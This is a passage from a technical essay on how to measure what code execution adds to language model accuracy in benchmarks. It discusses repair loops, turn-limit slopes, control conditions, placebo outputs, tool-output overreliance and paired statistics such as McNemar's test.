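| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
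|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Retry from the original prompt | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Retry with the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Retry with the failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |

Test output seems to have raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over its first attempt, but the same model scored 6.1 points higher when it started again instead. Verma attributes this to anchoring. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again.

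The difference had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current large models. In Arimbur's comparison with fresh attempts, repair became more worthwhile as models became more capable. The first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. An evaluator who allows further attempts should still run the control, and should record the score after each attempt so that readers can see what a single execution achieved.

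### MINT and the gain per extra turn

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the effect of extra turns with a benchmark called MINT. The models they tested are now outdated, but their way of measuring improvement is still instructive. The benchmark has 586 tasks from eight older datasets, covering reasoning, programming and actions in a simulated household. In each turn, a model could either run Python or propose a solution. The turn limit, *k*, ranged from one to five. With a limit of one, the model had to answer without running code, while a limit of two let it run code once and then answer, as in the two-phase protocol.

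If SR*ₖ* is the success rate with a limit of *k*, the gain per turn is the slope *b* of the straight line that minimises

Σ (*b* · *k* + *a* − SR*ₖ*)², summed over *k* = 1 to 5.

For five evenly spaced limits, this simplifies to

*b* = (2SR₅ + SR₄ − SR₂ − 2SR₁) / 10.

GPT-3.5's slope, for example, is (72.4 + 31.7 − 16.9 − 5.4) / 10, or about 8.2 points per turn. Across the models, the slopes ranged from about 1 to 8 points. Some of the success rates, in percent, were:

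| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 3.1 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B, base version | 0.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

Claude 2 beat Claude Instant 1 by 14.3 points with one turn but lost to it by 6.0 points with five. The number of turns can therefore change which model scores higher, and a ranking from a two-phase test may not hold in a multi-turn loop. The gain also varies from turn to turn, which a single slope doesn't show. GPT-3.5 gained 14.2 points from its second turn but only 4.5 from its fifth, and CodeLLaMA 7B did worse with five turns than with four.

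The slope reflects more than the value of running code. Each model could propose two solutions, and a simulated user replied "Your answer is wrong." if the first was wrong, so some of the gain must come from having a second guess. Wang and colleagues had also removed tasks that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns, which lowered its scores at the small turn limits and made its slope steeper.

### A task that depends on execution

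In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) came closer to separating execution from extra attempts. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the model's training data.) They built a puzzle from randomly generated Boolean circuits, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular circuit before.

A circuit turns a row of bits into one output bit. It consists of a series of terms, each of which uses its own switch bit and three of 12 shared data bits. A term equals 1 only if all four of its bits are 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

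The model gets the first *g* terms and 32 example rows with their outputs, and has to find the three data bits in the next term. Koplow and colleagues call *g* the depth. There are 220 possible choices, so a random guess succeeds about 0.45% of the time.

In every example row, the next term's switch is on and the switches of all later terms are off. The model can therefore calculate the known terms and cancel their effect on the output, which leaves the value of the next term. If the output is 0 but an odd number of known terms equal 1, for instance, the next term must also equal 1, so all three of its data bits are 1 in that row. With enough rows, usually only one choice of three bits fits. A short program can do the whole job:

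```python
from itertools import combinations

def is_on(term, data):
    return all(data[i] for i in term)

remaining = []
for switches, data, output in rows:
    for switch, term in zip(switches, known_terms):
        if switch and is_on(term, data):
            output = 1 - output
    remaining.append((data, output))

for choice in combinations(range(12), 3):
    if all(is_on(choice, data) == bit for data, bit in remaining):
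        print(choice)
```

These lines stay the same at any depth, though the program also needs the rows and known terms as data. Without an interpreter, a model has to do up to 8,160 evaluations for 255 known terms and 32 rows, and a single mistake can give the wrong value for a row.

Koplow and colleagues first tested four Qwen3 models. Two had 4 billion parameters and two had 30 billion, and one of each size was trained for long reasoning. Without code, accuracy fell as depth increased and approached chance at a depth of 31. When the models could run code up to ten times per problem, the smaller reasoning model stayed accurate, and the larger one was almost perfect at the greater depths. The other two models also improved, but their accuracy still declined with depth.

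The same thing happened with two much more capable models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. The table gives correct answers out of completed attempts:

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

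Four of Sol's attempts with code at a depth of 255 ended in server errors. Even if these count as wrong, its accuracy is 88%, compared with 1% without code. Evaluators need to vary the difficulty, because Sol already answered everything correctly without code at a depth of 15, and testing only at that depth would have shown no benefit from code, though the samples there are small.

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether having a good program helps a model that cannot run it. They took the two Qwen3 reasoning models after they had successfully used code at a depth of 31. They left the program and its output in the conversation, told the models they could not run any more code, and gave them new examples for the next term. The models made an initial prediction and could then revise it up to three times. Accuracy fell from 0.2% to 0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and stayed at 0.4% for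 the 30-billion-parameter one.

A correct program and several chances to reconsider thus did not make up for the lack of an interpreter. The experiment cannot show that the program is useless without one, because at this depth the models were already close to chance without code, and they had to do hundreds of evaluations by hand whether or not they had the program. Repeating the test at a depth of 3 or 7 would be useful, since a written procedure might help a model that can still do the calculation.

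Koplow and colleagues also varied the number of executions. At a depth of 127, one execution was often enough for the larger reasoning model, but the smaller model had to run and revise its code repeatedly to solve the problem reliably. On this task, a two-phase test would measure the larger model's ability fairly well but greatly underestimate what the smaller model could do in a loop.

### Whether models use the output

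A correct output helps only if the model bases its answer on it. Xu and colleagues audited mathematics solutions and found that models had ignored many correct results. To address this, their software measured how confident the model had been while writing its code, using the average probability of its most likely next token. If confidence was above a threshold, the software inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the result; if it was below, the software inserted one prompting the model to improve the code or rethink its approach. Average accuracy across five problem sets rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested.

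The prompts may have caused part of the original problem. The prompt for two of the models described the execution result as "only auxiliary" and left them free to disbelieve it. The audit also defined an ignored result broadly. The language model that sorted the cases could include any wrong answer whose code had returned something correct, even if only a sound intermediate step. In some of these cases, the model may have used the correct result and then made a later mistake.

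Models can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting a wrong result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code executor, then secretly changed every number the programs printed. In the main condition, they changed the size of each number by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half of the problems. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was 33.5% even on problems they usually solved without a tool. It ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, which could solve 93.6% of the problems unaided.

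Many models identified the conflict and still gave the wrong number. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted an altered result, 88% to 96% of those runs mentioned a conflict in their reasoning, and 64% to 73% contained the correct value. An evaluator who sees a successful check in the reasoning cannot assume that the final answer reflects it.

How the scaffold presents the output can matter more than the prompt. In a comparison of six models, the adoption rate was 40.2% when the altered numbers arrived as a tool result but only 1.8% when they were part of the user's message. Yang and colleagues point out that these conditions also differed in tool access and conversation structure, so the message type may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason for the report of a two-phase test to specify which type of message carried the output.

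An instruction to compare tool results with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task reduced adoption from 40.2% to 31.2%. An instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls had about the same effect, reducing it to 30.4%. Neither lowered accuracy when the results were correct. Only the instruction to compare would suit phase two, where the model cannot make another call. Unlike the output of an ordinary bug, the altered number in the experiment did not match the program that supposedly produced it. With `range(1, 1000)`, the output matches the program, but both are wrong.

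In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's answers follow from its intermediate steps. In one of their four benchmarks, a model traces a short Python function, writing down the value of each variable, and then gives the function's output. The researchers changed one value in the trace, calculated what the output should now be, and asked the model for its answer again. They counted a model as following its trace if its answers matched both the original and the edited traces.

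Qwen3-235B's answers were consistent with its original traces 74% of the time, but only 16% of its answers also stayed consistent after the edit. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 60% and 43%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at reading code bypass the trace and work out the answer from the function. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the edited trace contradicted the function, which was still available to the model. But it means that agreement between the trace and the answer is weak evidence that the model used the trace.

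When the models instead passed the edited steps to a tool that calculated the final answer, the gap between the two rates fell below 3 points in most cases. However, the tool's result counted as the answer, as in the design without a second phase. The smaller gap therefore does not show that a model will use a result it receives before answering.

An evaluator can measure both failures in a two-phase test by scoring the program's output separately from the final answer. If 430 of 500 outputs are right, and the model replaces 12 of these with wrong answers but corrects 14 of the 70 wrong ones, phase two changes the outcome on 26 questions. These changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy rises only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

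## Measuring the gain over unaided answering

Subtracting the score without code from the score with code usually doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter, because the two runs differ in other ways. The run with code imposes a stricter format and uses two model calls instead of one, and the model may reason for more or less time before it answers. Each of these differences can change the score, apart from any effect of running a program.

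Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly when it has to answer at once and 62% with chain of thought. In the two-phase format, it gets 52% when it receives no output and 74% when it receives the real output. The evaluator could correctly report a tool gain of 34 points over direct answering, 12 over chain of thought, or 22 over the same format without output. A researcher who wants to know what execution adds needs the 22-point gain. A company deciding whether to give its users an interpreter needs the 12-point gain, which also accounts for the 10 points the model loses by switching from chain of thought to the two-phase format.

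### A ladder of controls

The way to separate these effects is to run several conditions on the same questions, each as close as possible to the one before it:

| Condition | What the model writes | What it receives before answering | What a change from the row above reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Only the answer | Nothing | |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning, then the answer | Nothing | Written reasoning |
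| Simulated execution | A program, its own working-out of the result, then the answer | Nothing | Expressing the method as code |
| Tool format, empty output | A program, then the answer in a second call | A notice that there is no output | The format and the extra call |
| Real execution | A program, then the answer in a second call | The program's output | Execution |

For the earlier question about numbers divisible by 6 or 10 but not by 15, a model answering directly would write only 200. With chain of thought, it could write 233 − 33 = 200. In simulated execution, it would write the program and then work out for itself what the program prints. In the fourth condition, it would submit the program and receive a line such as "Output withheld. Answer without it." It would see the three printed counts only in the last condition.

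In a two-phase test, the model finishes its program before it receives any output, so the later conditions take little extra work to run. The evaluator can save the program and run phase two from that point several times: with the real output, with the notice, and with an instruction to work out the output by hand. Because all three versions start from the same program, a difference between their results can't be due to one condition getting a better program by luck. This is much harder to arrange in an interleaved tool loop, where the second program depends on the output of the first.

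Evaluators should check the length of the reasoning in every condition. A reasoning model may reason privately for thousands of tokens before it gives a "direct" answer, which makes that condition a hidden chain of thought. Evaluators should switch off private reasoning for direct answers or report how many tokens it used. In simulated execution, the model may reach the reply limit because, as Lin and Xu noted, written working grows with the size of the problem and a program does not. If a simulation stops at that limit, the model may have been able to trace the code but lacked the space to finish.

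Extra model calls can also raise a score. In *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (2026), small models answered multiple-choice questions with the help of generated programs that could call them several times and retry invalid answers. Excluding the results where direct answering scored zero, only the assisted model was right in 4,521 of 13,256 cases, and only the direct one was right in 872. That is a gain of 27.5 points, but the study did not test direct answering with a similar number of calls and a majority vote, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the code. In a two-phase test, a fairer unaided run would also use two calls, with the model rereading its reasoning in the second and then confirming or changing its answer.

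### Weak baselines, then and now

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) warned early about comparisons with weak baselines. Researchers who proposed a new way of using tools had often compared it with a single no-tool prompt on a single model. The paper reports 342 experiments with five tool strategies, four models and four datasets, using Google search for factual questions and a calculator for arithmetic. A baseline without tools had the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, including five of the eight from the two arithmetic datasets.

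In six of those ten cases, a baseline that resembles simulated execution won. The model received the prompt written for the tool, but with tool calls disabled, and wrote the tool's results itself. Chain of thought won the other four. An evaluator who had tried only one of these baselines would often have overestimated what the tool added. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend testing several kinds of no-tool baseline, with more than one model and more than one set of worked examples, while keeping the tool the same and counting the tokens each method uses.

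Their models included GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM, which learned to use the tools from three to seven examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to use tools, and the gains on suitable tasks can be very large, as with Koplow and colleagues' circuit puzzles. The recommendations still apply, but the baseline can now be weak for two other reasons.

Training can inflate the gain by weakening a model's unaided answers. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* describes a model trained only on examples with tools that then had to solve a competition problem without them. It wrote code, made up the output, treated that output as evidence and wrote more code. It did this more than 1,500 times and reached its limit of 81,920 tokens without giving an answer. This is a single case, and the remedy was to add examples of reasoning in words to the training. Still, an evaluator should check the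 unaided replies for invented output. If it is common, a large tool gain may mean that training damaged the model's ability to work without the tool.

The other is leaving an unused tool in the settings. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. With no tool, the models answered 98.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when the same questions came with a related tool that could not answer them, such as a lookup for astronomical data. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of attempts. It correctly named an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected.

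A general Python tool probably suggests fewer restrictions than a weather lookup does, so the drop in a code evaluation may be much smaller. But the problem is easy to avoid by leaving the tool definition out of the unaided run. Telling a model to ignore its interpreter is a different condition. Paturi and colleagues also told the models that the tool was optional and did not limit what they could answer. This raised accuracy by 27.8 to 45.6 points for the four models that had lost most, but all four still scored 5.8 to 35 points below their results with no tool.

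### Real and simulated execution compared

In their study of 40 algorithmic tasks, Tong and colleagues used simulated execution to find out why code helps. The model solved each problem in ordinary language, with code forbidden, and also by writing a Python function and working through it in words in the same reply. Python then ran the function, and its result counted as the answer for real execution.

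The tasks included arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and hard optimisation problems. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, which gives 20,034 results for every condition:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Change from the row above (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in language | 17.21 | | |
| Simulated execution | 17.37 | +0.15 | −0.30 to +0.61 |
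| Real execution | 48.84 | +31.47 | +29.20 to +33.71 |

(The changes were calculated from unrounded scores.) Writing the method as code made almost no difference to accuracy, but running the code nearly tripled it. The interval for simulated execution rules out an average effect of even one point on these problems. The effect varied slightly between models. Simulation lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 1.2 points and raised that of Codestral, a model built for coding, by 0.8.

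Because simulated and real execution start from the same program, each pair of results falls into one of four groups. Tong and colleagues report the two discordant shares, where exactly one of the conditions is right, and the other two follow from the accuracies:

| Share of all results (%) | Real execution right | Real execution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.76 | 1.61 |
| Simulation wrong | 33.08 | 49.55 |

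In 33.08% of cases, the program was correct but the model did not reach the right answer when it worked through the code itself. In 1.61%, the program failed or gave a wrong result but the model answered correctly. The 31.47-point gain is the difference between these shares. The model reached the right answer by simulating the code only 32% of the time when the program was correct (15.76/48.84) and about 3% of the time when the program failed or was wrong (1.61/51.16).

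Even 3% may overstate how often a model repaired a bad program by reasoning about it. The model could have ignored its code and solved the problem from the question, and the data don't show which happened. The 3% is also not a sound estimate of how many errors a model will catch in phase two, because there the model sees the output and can be told to check it, while here it was told to simulate the program.

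The size of the gain depends on the mix of tasks. Real execution added 53 points over simulation on the hardest optimisation problems and 39 on simple arithmetic, but only 2.5 on a group that included string matching. On 10 of the 40 tasks, all three conditions scored zero. Some of these were sorting and scheduling tasks, and sorting a list takes one line of Python, so the required answer format or the scoring probably caused the zeros. The zeros lower all three averages but don't change their order.

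None of the six models was among the strongest even when the study appeared. Two better ones attempted 350 of the problems once, and the results are harder to read because many are missing:

| Model | Language | Simulated execution | Real execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |

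If the missing results count as wrong, GPT-5.4 scores 50.0% with real execution, still about 7 points above its score in language. For Opus, the order reverses, with 49.7% in language, 33.1% in simulation and 30.6% with real execution. Nobody can know which of the missing answers would have been right, so the Opus results are weak evidence about any of the three methods. GPT-5.4's smaller gain, however, suggests that a stronger model can do more of these calculations unaided. Evaluators testing current models would need larger problems to see the effect clearly, as Koplow and colleagues did with deeper circuits.

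This design also has no second phase, because Python's result is the final answer. The 31 points therefore don't include what a model would gain by correcting a bad result or lose by rejecting a good one. The tasks all have exact solutions that a program can compute, so the gain is not evidence about questions that depend on knowledge or judgement.

### What the tool format costs

Simulated execution involves no tool calls, so it cannot show whether the tool format itself does harm. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to measure that cost. They took 500 GSM8K word problems and added four further versions of each, with extra sentences that paraphrased the facts or distracted from them. The models could use a calculator. Accuracy over all 2,500 versions, in percent, was:

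| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 |
| Working calculator | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows splits exactly into three steps:

calculator − chain of thought = (format − chain of thought) + (empty calls − format) + (calculator − empty calls).

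For Qwen3-4B, this gives −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the −54.20 to the overhead of the tool-calling protocol and the +21.44 to the benefit of computation. They call the loss a tool-use tax and conclude that the calculator helped, but not enough to offset it.

The overall loss of 33 points is reliable, but the way it is split is uncertain. The prompt for the tool condition included instructions to call the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". When the calculator returns nothing useful, a model that obeys cannot get the number, and it may mistake the empty result for a real one. The 54 points therefore include the effect of missing information, and possibly of misleading results, along with any burden from the format.

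The accuracy with empty calls is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total. If a more helpful notice had let Qwen3-4B score 70% without any output, the protocol overhead would have been 14.84 points instead of 54.20. The calculator would then appear to have lowered accuracy by 17.92 points instead of raising it by 21.44, but the total would still be −33.36.

In another of their conditions, the model made calls in the same way, but the tool always returned the correct final answer. Qwen3-4B then scored 89.20%, above its chain-of-thought score, so the format did not prevent it from giving a right answer when it had the information. This is an easy test, since a model that receives the answer hardly needs to reason. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 82.24%, about 8 points below its chain-of-thought score, which looks more like a real loss from the format. Even that is uncertain,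 because a model that calls the tool for the first step of a calculation and receives the final answer may well misinterpret it.

Some of the 33-point loss probably comes from this particular prompt. The chain-of-thought version called for the calculation before the answer, while the tool version called for a final reply with the answer before the explanation. A calculator also evaluates only one expression at a time, so the model has to plan the steps and carry results between calls, whereas a Python program can contain the whole solution. In 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures with the calculator, the model had made too few successful calls to complete the reference calculation.

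The distracting sentences don't explain the loss. On the original problems, without any added sentences, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with chain of thought and 51.2% with the calculator, a wider gap than the average. The loss was far smaller on HotPotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several passages. Moving to empty calls lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score there by only 0.78 points, perhaps because the passages were still in its prompt. An evaluator should measure the loss from the protocol separately for each kind of question and not reuse a figure from another benchmark.

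*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why empty tool results can disadvantage a model trained with full ones. Its models answered questions about images and could call a tool to crop them. In both training and testing, one version received the cropped image and the other received only the text "[Image output skipped]". With 65,000 training examples, the second version scored 1.39 points higher on average across six benchmarks.

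If the crop had been removed only at test time, accuracy could have fallen because the model lost the crop or because its training had never included a missing one. Most evaluators cannot retrain a model to remove this ambiguity, but they can reduce it by stating plainly in the notice that the output is unavailable and that the model may work by hand. The result with pictures does not suggest that program output is dispensable, because a crop only shows part of an image the model already has, while the result of a long calculation is new to it.

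### How to read the overlap ratio

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the calculator helped with problems that the model could not already solve. They took the cases that were right with the calculator and wrong with empty calls, and calculated

overlap = (those also right with chain of thought) / (all such cases).

Qwen3-4B also answered 603 of 673 cases correctly with chain of thought, an overlap of 89.6%. The researchers conclude that most of the calculator's apparent benefit was redundant.

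The overlap is near 90% mainly because the problems were easy for these models. Qwen3-4B solved 85.44% of all the problems with chain of thought, so a random sample of problems would have an overlap of about 85%. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B, which solved 91.4% overall, and 95.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, which solved 90.7%.

A direct comparison with chain of thought is more useful, and the reported figures are enough to reconstruct it. Qwen3-4B got 1,198 of 2,500 cases wrong with the calculator and 364 wrong with chain of thought. It got 247 cases wrong with both (20.6% of its calculator errors). The model therefore solved 117 cases only with the calculator and 951 only with chain of thought. The calculator sometimes helped, though some of the 117 may be chance, since a second attempt with chain of thought would also have solved a few.

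### Placebo output

An empty result reduces the amount of text a model receives as well as the information in it, while a placebo removes the information but keeps the amount of text the same. Bellam (2026) used a placebo in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, a study of code localization, where a model reads a bug report and must name the functions that need changing. He tested nine models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 tasks, five times per condition, and fixed his main hypotheses and tests before the runs.

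All the models could read the files and search them for text. In the full condition, they also had tools that searched by meaning and followed links between parts of the code. The placebo condition kept the same tool names, output format and limit on turns, but the tools displayed functions chosen at random from the same software project.

The real tools beat the placebo for eight of the nine models. For most of them, the placebo was no better or worse than text search alone, so the gain came from the information and not from having more tools to call. Formatting cannot account for the whole gain either, because the placebo printed locations in the same form as the real tools and still did worse. This needed checking because small models often failed to write a location in the required form, and the tools printed locations they could copy. Qwen3-4B gave at least one valid location in 44%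 of runs with text search and 83% with the full tools. A placebo that returned empty results would have removed these examples of the format along with the information, so it could not have separated the two effects.

The placebo, which returned random output, lowered accuracy for two small models. Gemma 4 E2B scored 14.6% with text search alone and 22.6% with the real tools, so a user gains about 8 points by adding them. The placebo lowered the model's score by 4.4 points, which puts the real tools about 12.5 points above the placebo. Part of that larger gap comes from the harm that useless information does.

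That harm could be far greater in a two-phase test, because a random number looks like an answer, whereas a random function may look irrelevant to a bug report. In the experiment with altered arithmetic results described earlier, models often gave the false number as their answer. If an evaluator used such numbers as a placebo, the difference between the real-output and placebo scores would mostly measure how readily the model accepts tool output. A better placebo is output of about the same length from a program for another question, such as a list of train times after the divisibility question. This output is recognizably irrelevant, but the model still has to process it. Comparing the score under this placebo with the score under the plain "output withheld" notice shows whether extra text alone makes a difference.

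### Comparing the answers question by question

Once the conditions are in place, the evaluator should compare them on each question and not just subtract two averages. Suppose a model attempts 200 questions once with code and once without:

| | Right without code | Wrong without code |
|---|---|---|
| Right with code | 110 | 30 |
| Wrong with code | 10 | 50 |

It gets 140 right with code (70%) and 120 without (60%). The 110 questions it always gets right and the 50 it always gets wrong contribute nothing to the difference. With *b* = 30 questions right only with code, *c* = 10 right only without and *n* = 200 in all,

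gain = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 20/200 = 10 points.

The standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(40 − 2)/200 ≈ 3.1 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 4 to 16 points. If the evaluator treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the interval would be about 1 to 19 points. Pairing the scores by question gives a more precise result from the same runs because both conditions use the same easy and hard questions.

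McNemar's test asks whether a split of 30 to 10 could easily arise if each discordant question were equally likely to favour either condition. Its statistic is

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 400/40 = 10.

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The test does not show why the two runs differ. If the model wrote code in one run and only answered directly in the other, a statistic of 10 could be due entirely to the extra room to reason, not to the code itself.

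The same 10-point gain can come from very different results. If code fixed 20 questions and broke none, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points. If 60 questions were right only with code and 40 were right only without it, the interval would be about 0 to 20. In the second case, an evaluator should look for a kind of question on which code does harm, because the average gain doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction.

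Some of the differences between conditions will be due to chance. If a model has an even chance of solving a question each time, two identical runs will disagree on it half the time. So code did not necessarily do harm on the 10 questions the model got right only without it. Running each condition several times reduces the effect of chance. The evaluator averages the attempts for each question under each condition, subtracts one average from the other, and calculates the interval from these 200 differences. In Bellam's study, run-to-run variation made up 38% to 89% of the variance in such differences, even after averaging over five runs.

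Repeated attempts at a problem do not count as extra problems, though. Tong and colleagues had 20,034 results per condition but only 1,113 problems, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole problems. Zhang and colleagues' 2,500 cases were five versions each of 500 problems, and treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

The more models and conditions an evaluator compares, the more likely one difference will look significant by chance. Bellam corrected for this across 27 comparisons. His 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points with the full tools, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.5, which would have been significant if tested alone. After the correction, the *p*-value was 0.056, just above his threshold of 0.05, so he counted the result as unsupported.

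A result that isn't significant also doesn't show that code made no difference. If 21 of 200 questions are right only with code and 17 are right only without it, the gain is 2 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 8, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a real loss. An evaluator needs roughly 620 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points when the two runs disagree on 20% of questions. It is worth running a small trial to estimate how often the runs disagree before deciding how many questions the full test should have.

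## Separating coding ability from subject ability

Two models can get the same score when using code even if one knows the subject better and the other writes more reliable programs. An evaluator can tell the two apart by recording how far each failed attempt got.

### Three rates in one score

In the simplest case, the program's result is the answer, and a reply without a working program counts as wrong. Let *f* be the share of replies that contain a program in the required format, *q* the share of those programs that run to the end, and *m* the share of completed runs that give the correct answer. Then

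accuracy = *f* · *q* · *m*.

Suppose model A has rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, which multiply to 68.4%. Model B has rates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70, which multiply to 68.6%. On 1,000 questions, their attempts would end like this:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No program in the required format | 50 | 10 |
| Program crashed or ran out of time | 95 | 10 |
| Program ran but gave a wrong result | 171 | 294 |
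| Correct | 684 | 686 |

Model A gets no result on 145 questions, compared with 20 for model B. If a better scaffold got every program to run and *m* stayed the same, A would score 80% and B 70%.

That projection assumes the lost questions are no harder than the others, which may be wrong. On the hardest questions in *FinMMR* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations that involve images as well as text, only 10.9% of QVQ-72B-Preview's programs ran, and the model scored 6.2%. Dividing 6.2 by 10.9 gives an accuracy of about 57% when a program ran. This figure isn't comparable with the other models' average of 37.6% with code, because QVQ's few working programs may have been for the easiest of these questions, and the other models' average includes their own failed programs. A fairer comparison between two models uses only the questions on which both models' programs ran.

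The execution rate also depends on whether the test allows debugging. In *CodePDE* (2025), where models write programs to solve partial differential equations, an average of 41% of programs ran on the first attempt and 84% ran after up to four rounds of debugging. A two-phase test measures only the first-attempt rate.

### When phase two rescues a failed program

With a second phase, the model can still answer correctly after its program fails. As in the formula for sandbox failures, let *b* be its accuracy on questions with no usable output. If *m* now stands for the accuracy of the final answer after a completed run,

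accuracy = *f* · *q* · *m* + (1 − *f* · *q*) · *b*.

If *b* is 0.4 for both models and the other rates stay the same, A rises to 74.2% and B only to 69.4%. Model A gains more because it has more failures to recover from. Its higher score reflects its ability to answer those questions without code, so it would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of programming.

In *Logic-LM*, an early system by Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), models translate logic problems into formulas for a solver, a program that derives the answer. If the solver could not run the formulas, the system used the model's chain-of-thought answer instead. On a set of questions from the American law school admission test, 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore answered 19.6% of all the questions correctly, and the chain-of-thought answers supplied the other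 23.4 points of the system's 43.0% score.

The other 23.5 points, more than half of the system's correct answers, came from the fallback rather than the solver. The fallback must have been right on about 35% of the remaining questions. That is the accuracy one would expect without the solver, since GPT-4 scored 35.1% on the whole set with chain of thought.

The same results show why accuracy after execution can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored 57.7% on this measure, almost equal to GPT-4's 60.0%. But only about 26 of GPT-3.5's 231 translations ran (11.3%), compared with about 75 of GPT-4's. A score based on 26 questions has a margin of error of about ±19 points, and those questions may well have been the easiest to translate.

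### Protocol, execution and mathematics

Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, sorted failures in a similar way. They presented each of 85 school algebra problems as a story, an equation, and a description of the equation in words. In one story, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3 miles per hour. The whole trip takes six hours, and the question is how far he went. In the equation version, the task is to solve *x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, which gives *x* = 360/23, or about 15.7 miles each way.

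In the code condition, five models had to reply with nothing but Python between fixed markers and store the result in a named variable. They were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. The restricted environment supplied exact fractions and some square roots, but it allowed no imports and no access to files or the network. Nath and colleagues sorted failures into three kinds:

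- A protocol failure breaks the output rules. A correct program for George's trip would fall here if it began with `from fractions import Fraction`, because the rules forbid imports.
- An execution failure is a program that crashes or runs out of time, for example because it misspells a variable name.
- A mathematical failure is a program that runs and gives a wrong answer. Averaging George's two speeds, for instance, leads to 34.5 miles each way.

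Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were protocol failures. Some other models more often wrote programs that crashed or gave a wrong answer. Nath and colleagues suggest that Gemini often had correct or nearly correct reasoning but failed to follow the strict format. This is plausible, but counting protocol failures cannot confirm it, since a rejected reply has no result to check. An evaluator could extract the code from the rejected replies and run it in a less restricted sandbox. If most of those programs gave the right answer, that would show that the format caused most of the protocol failures.

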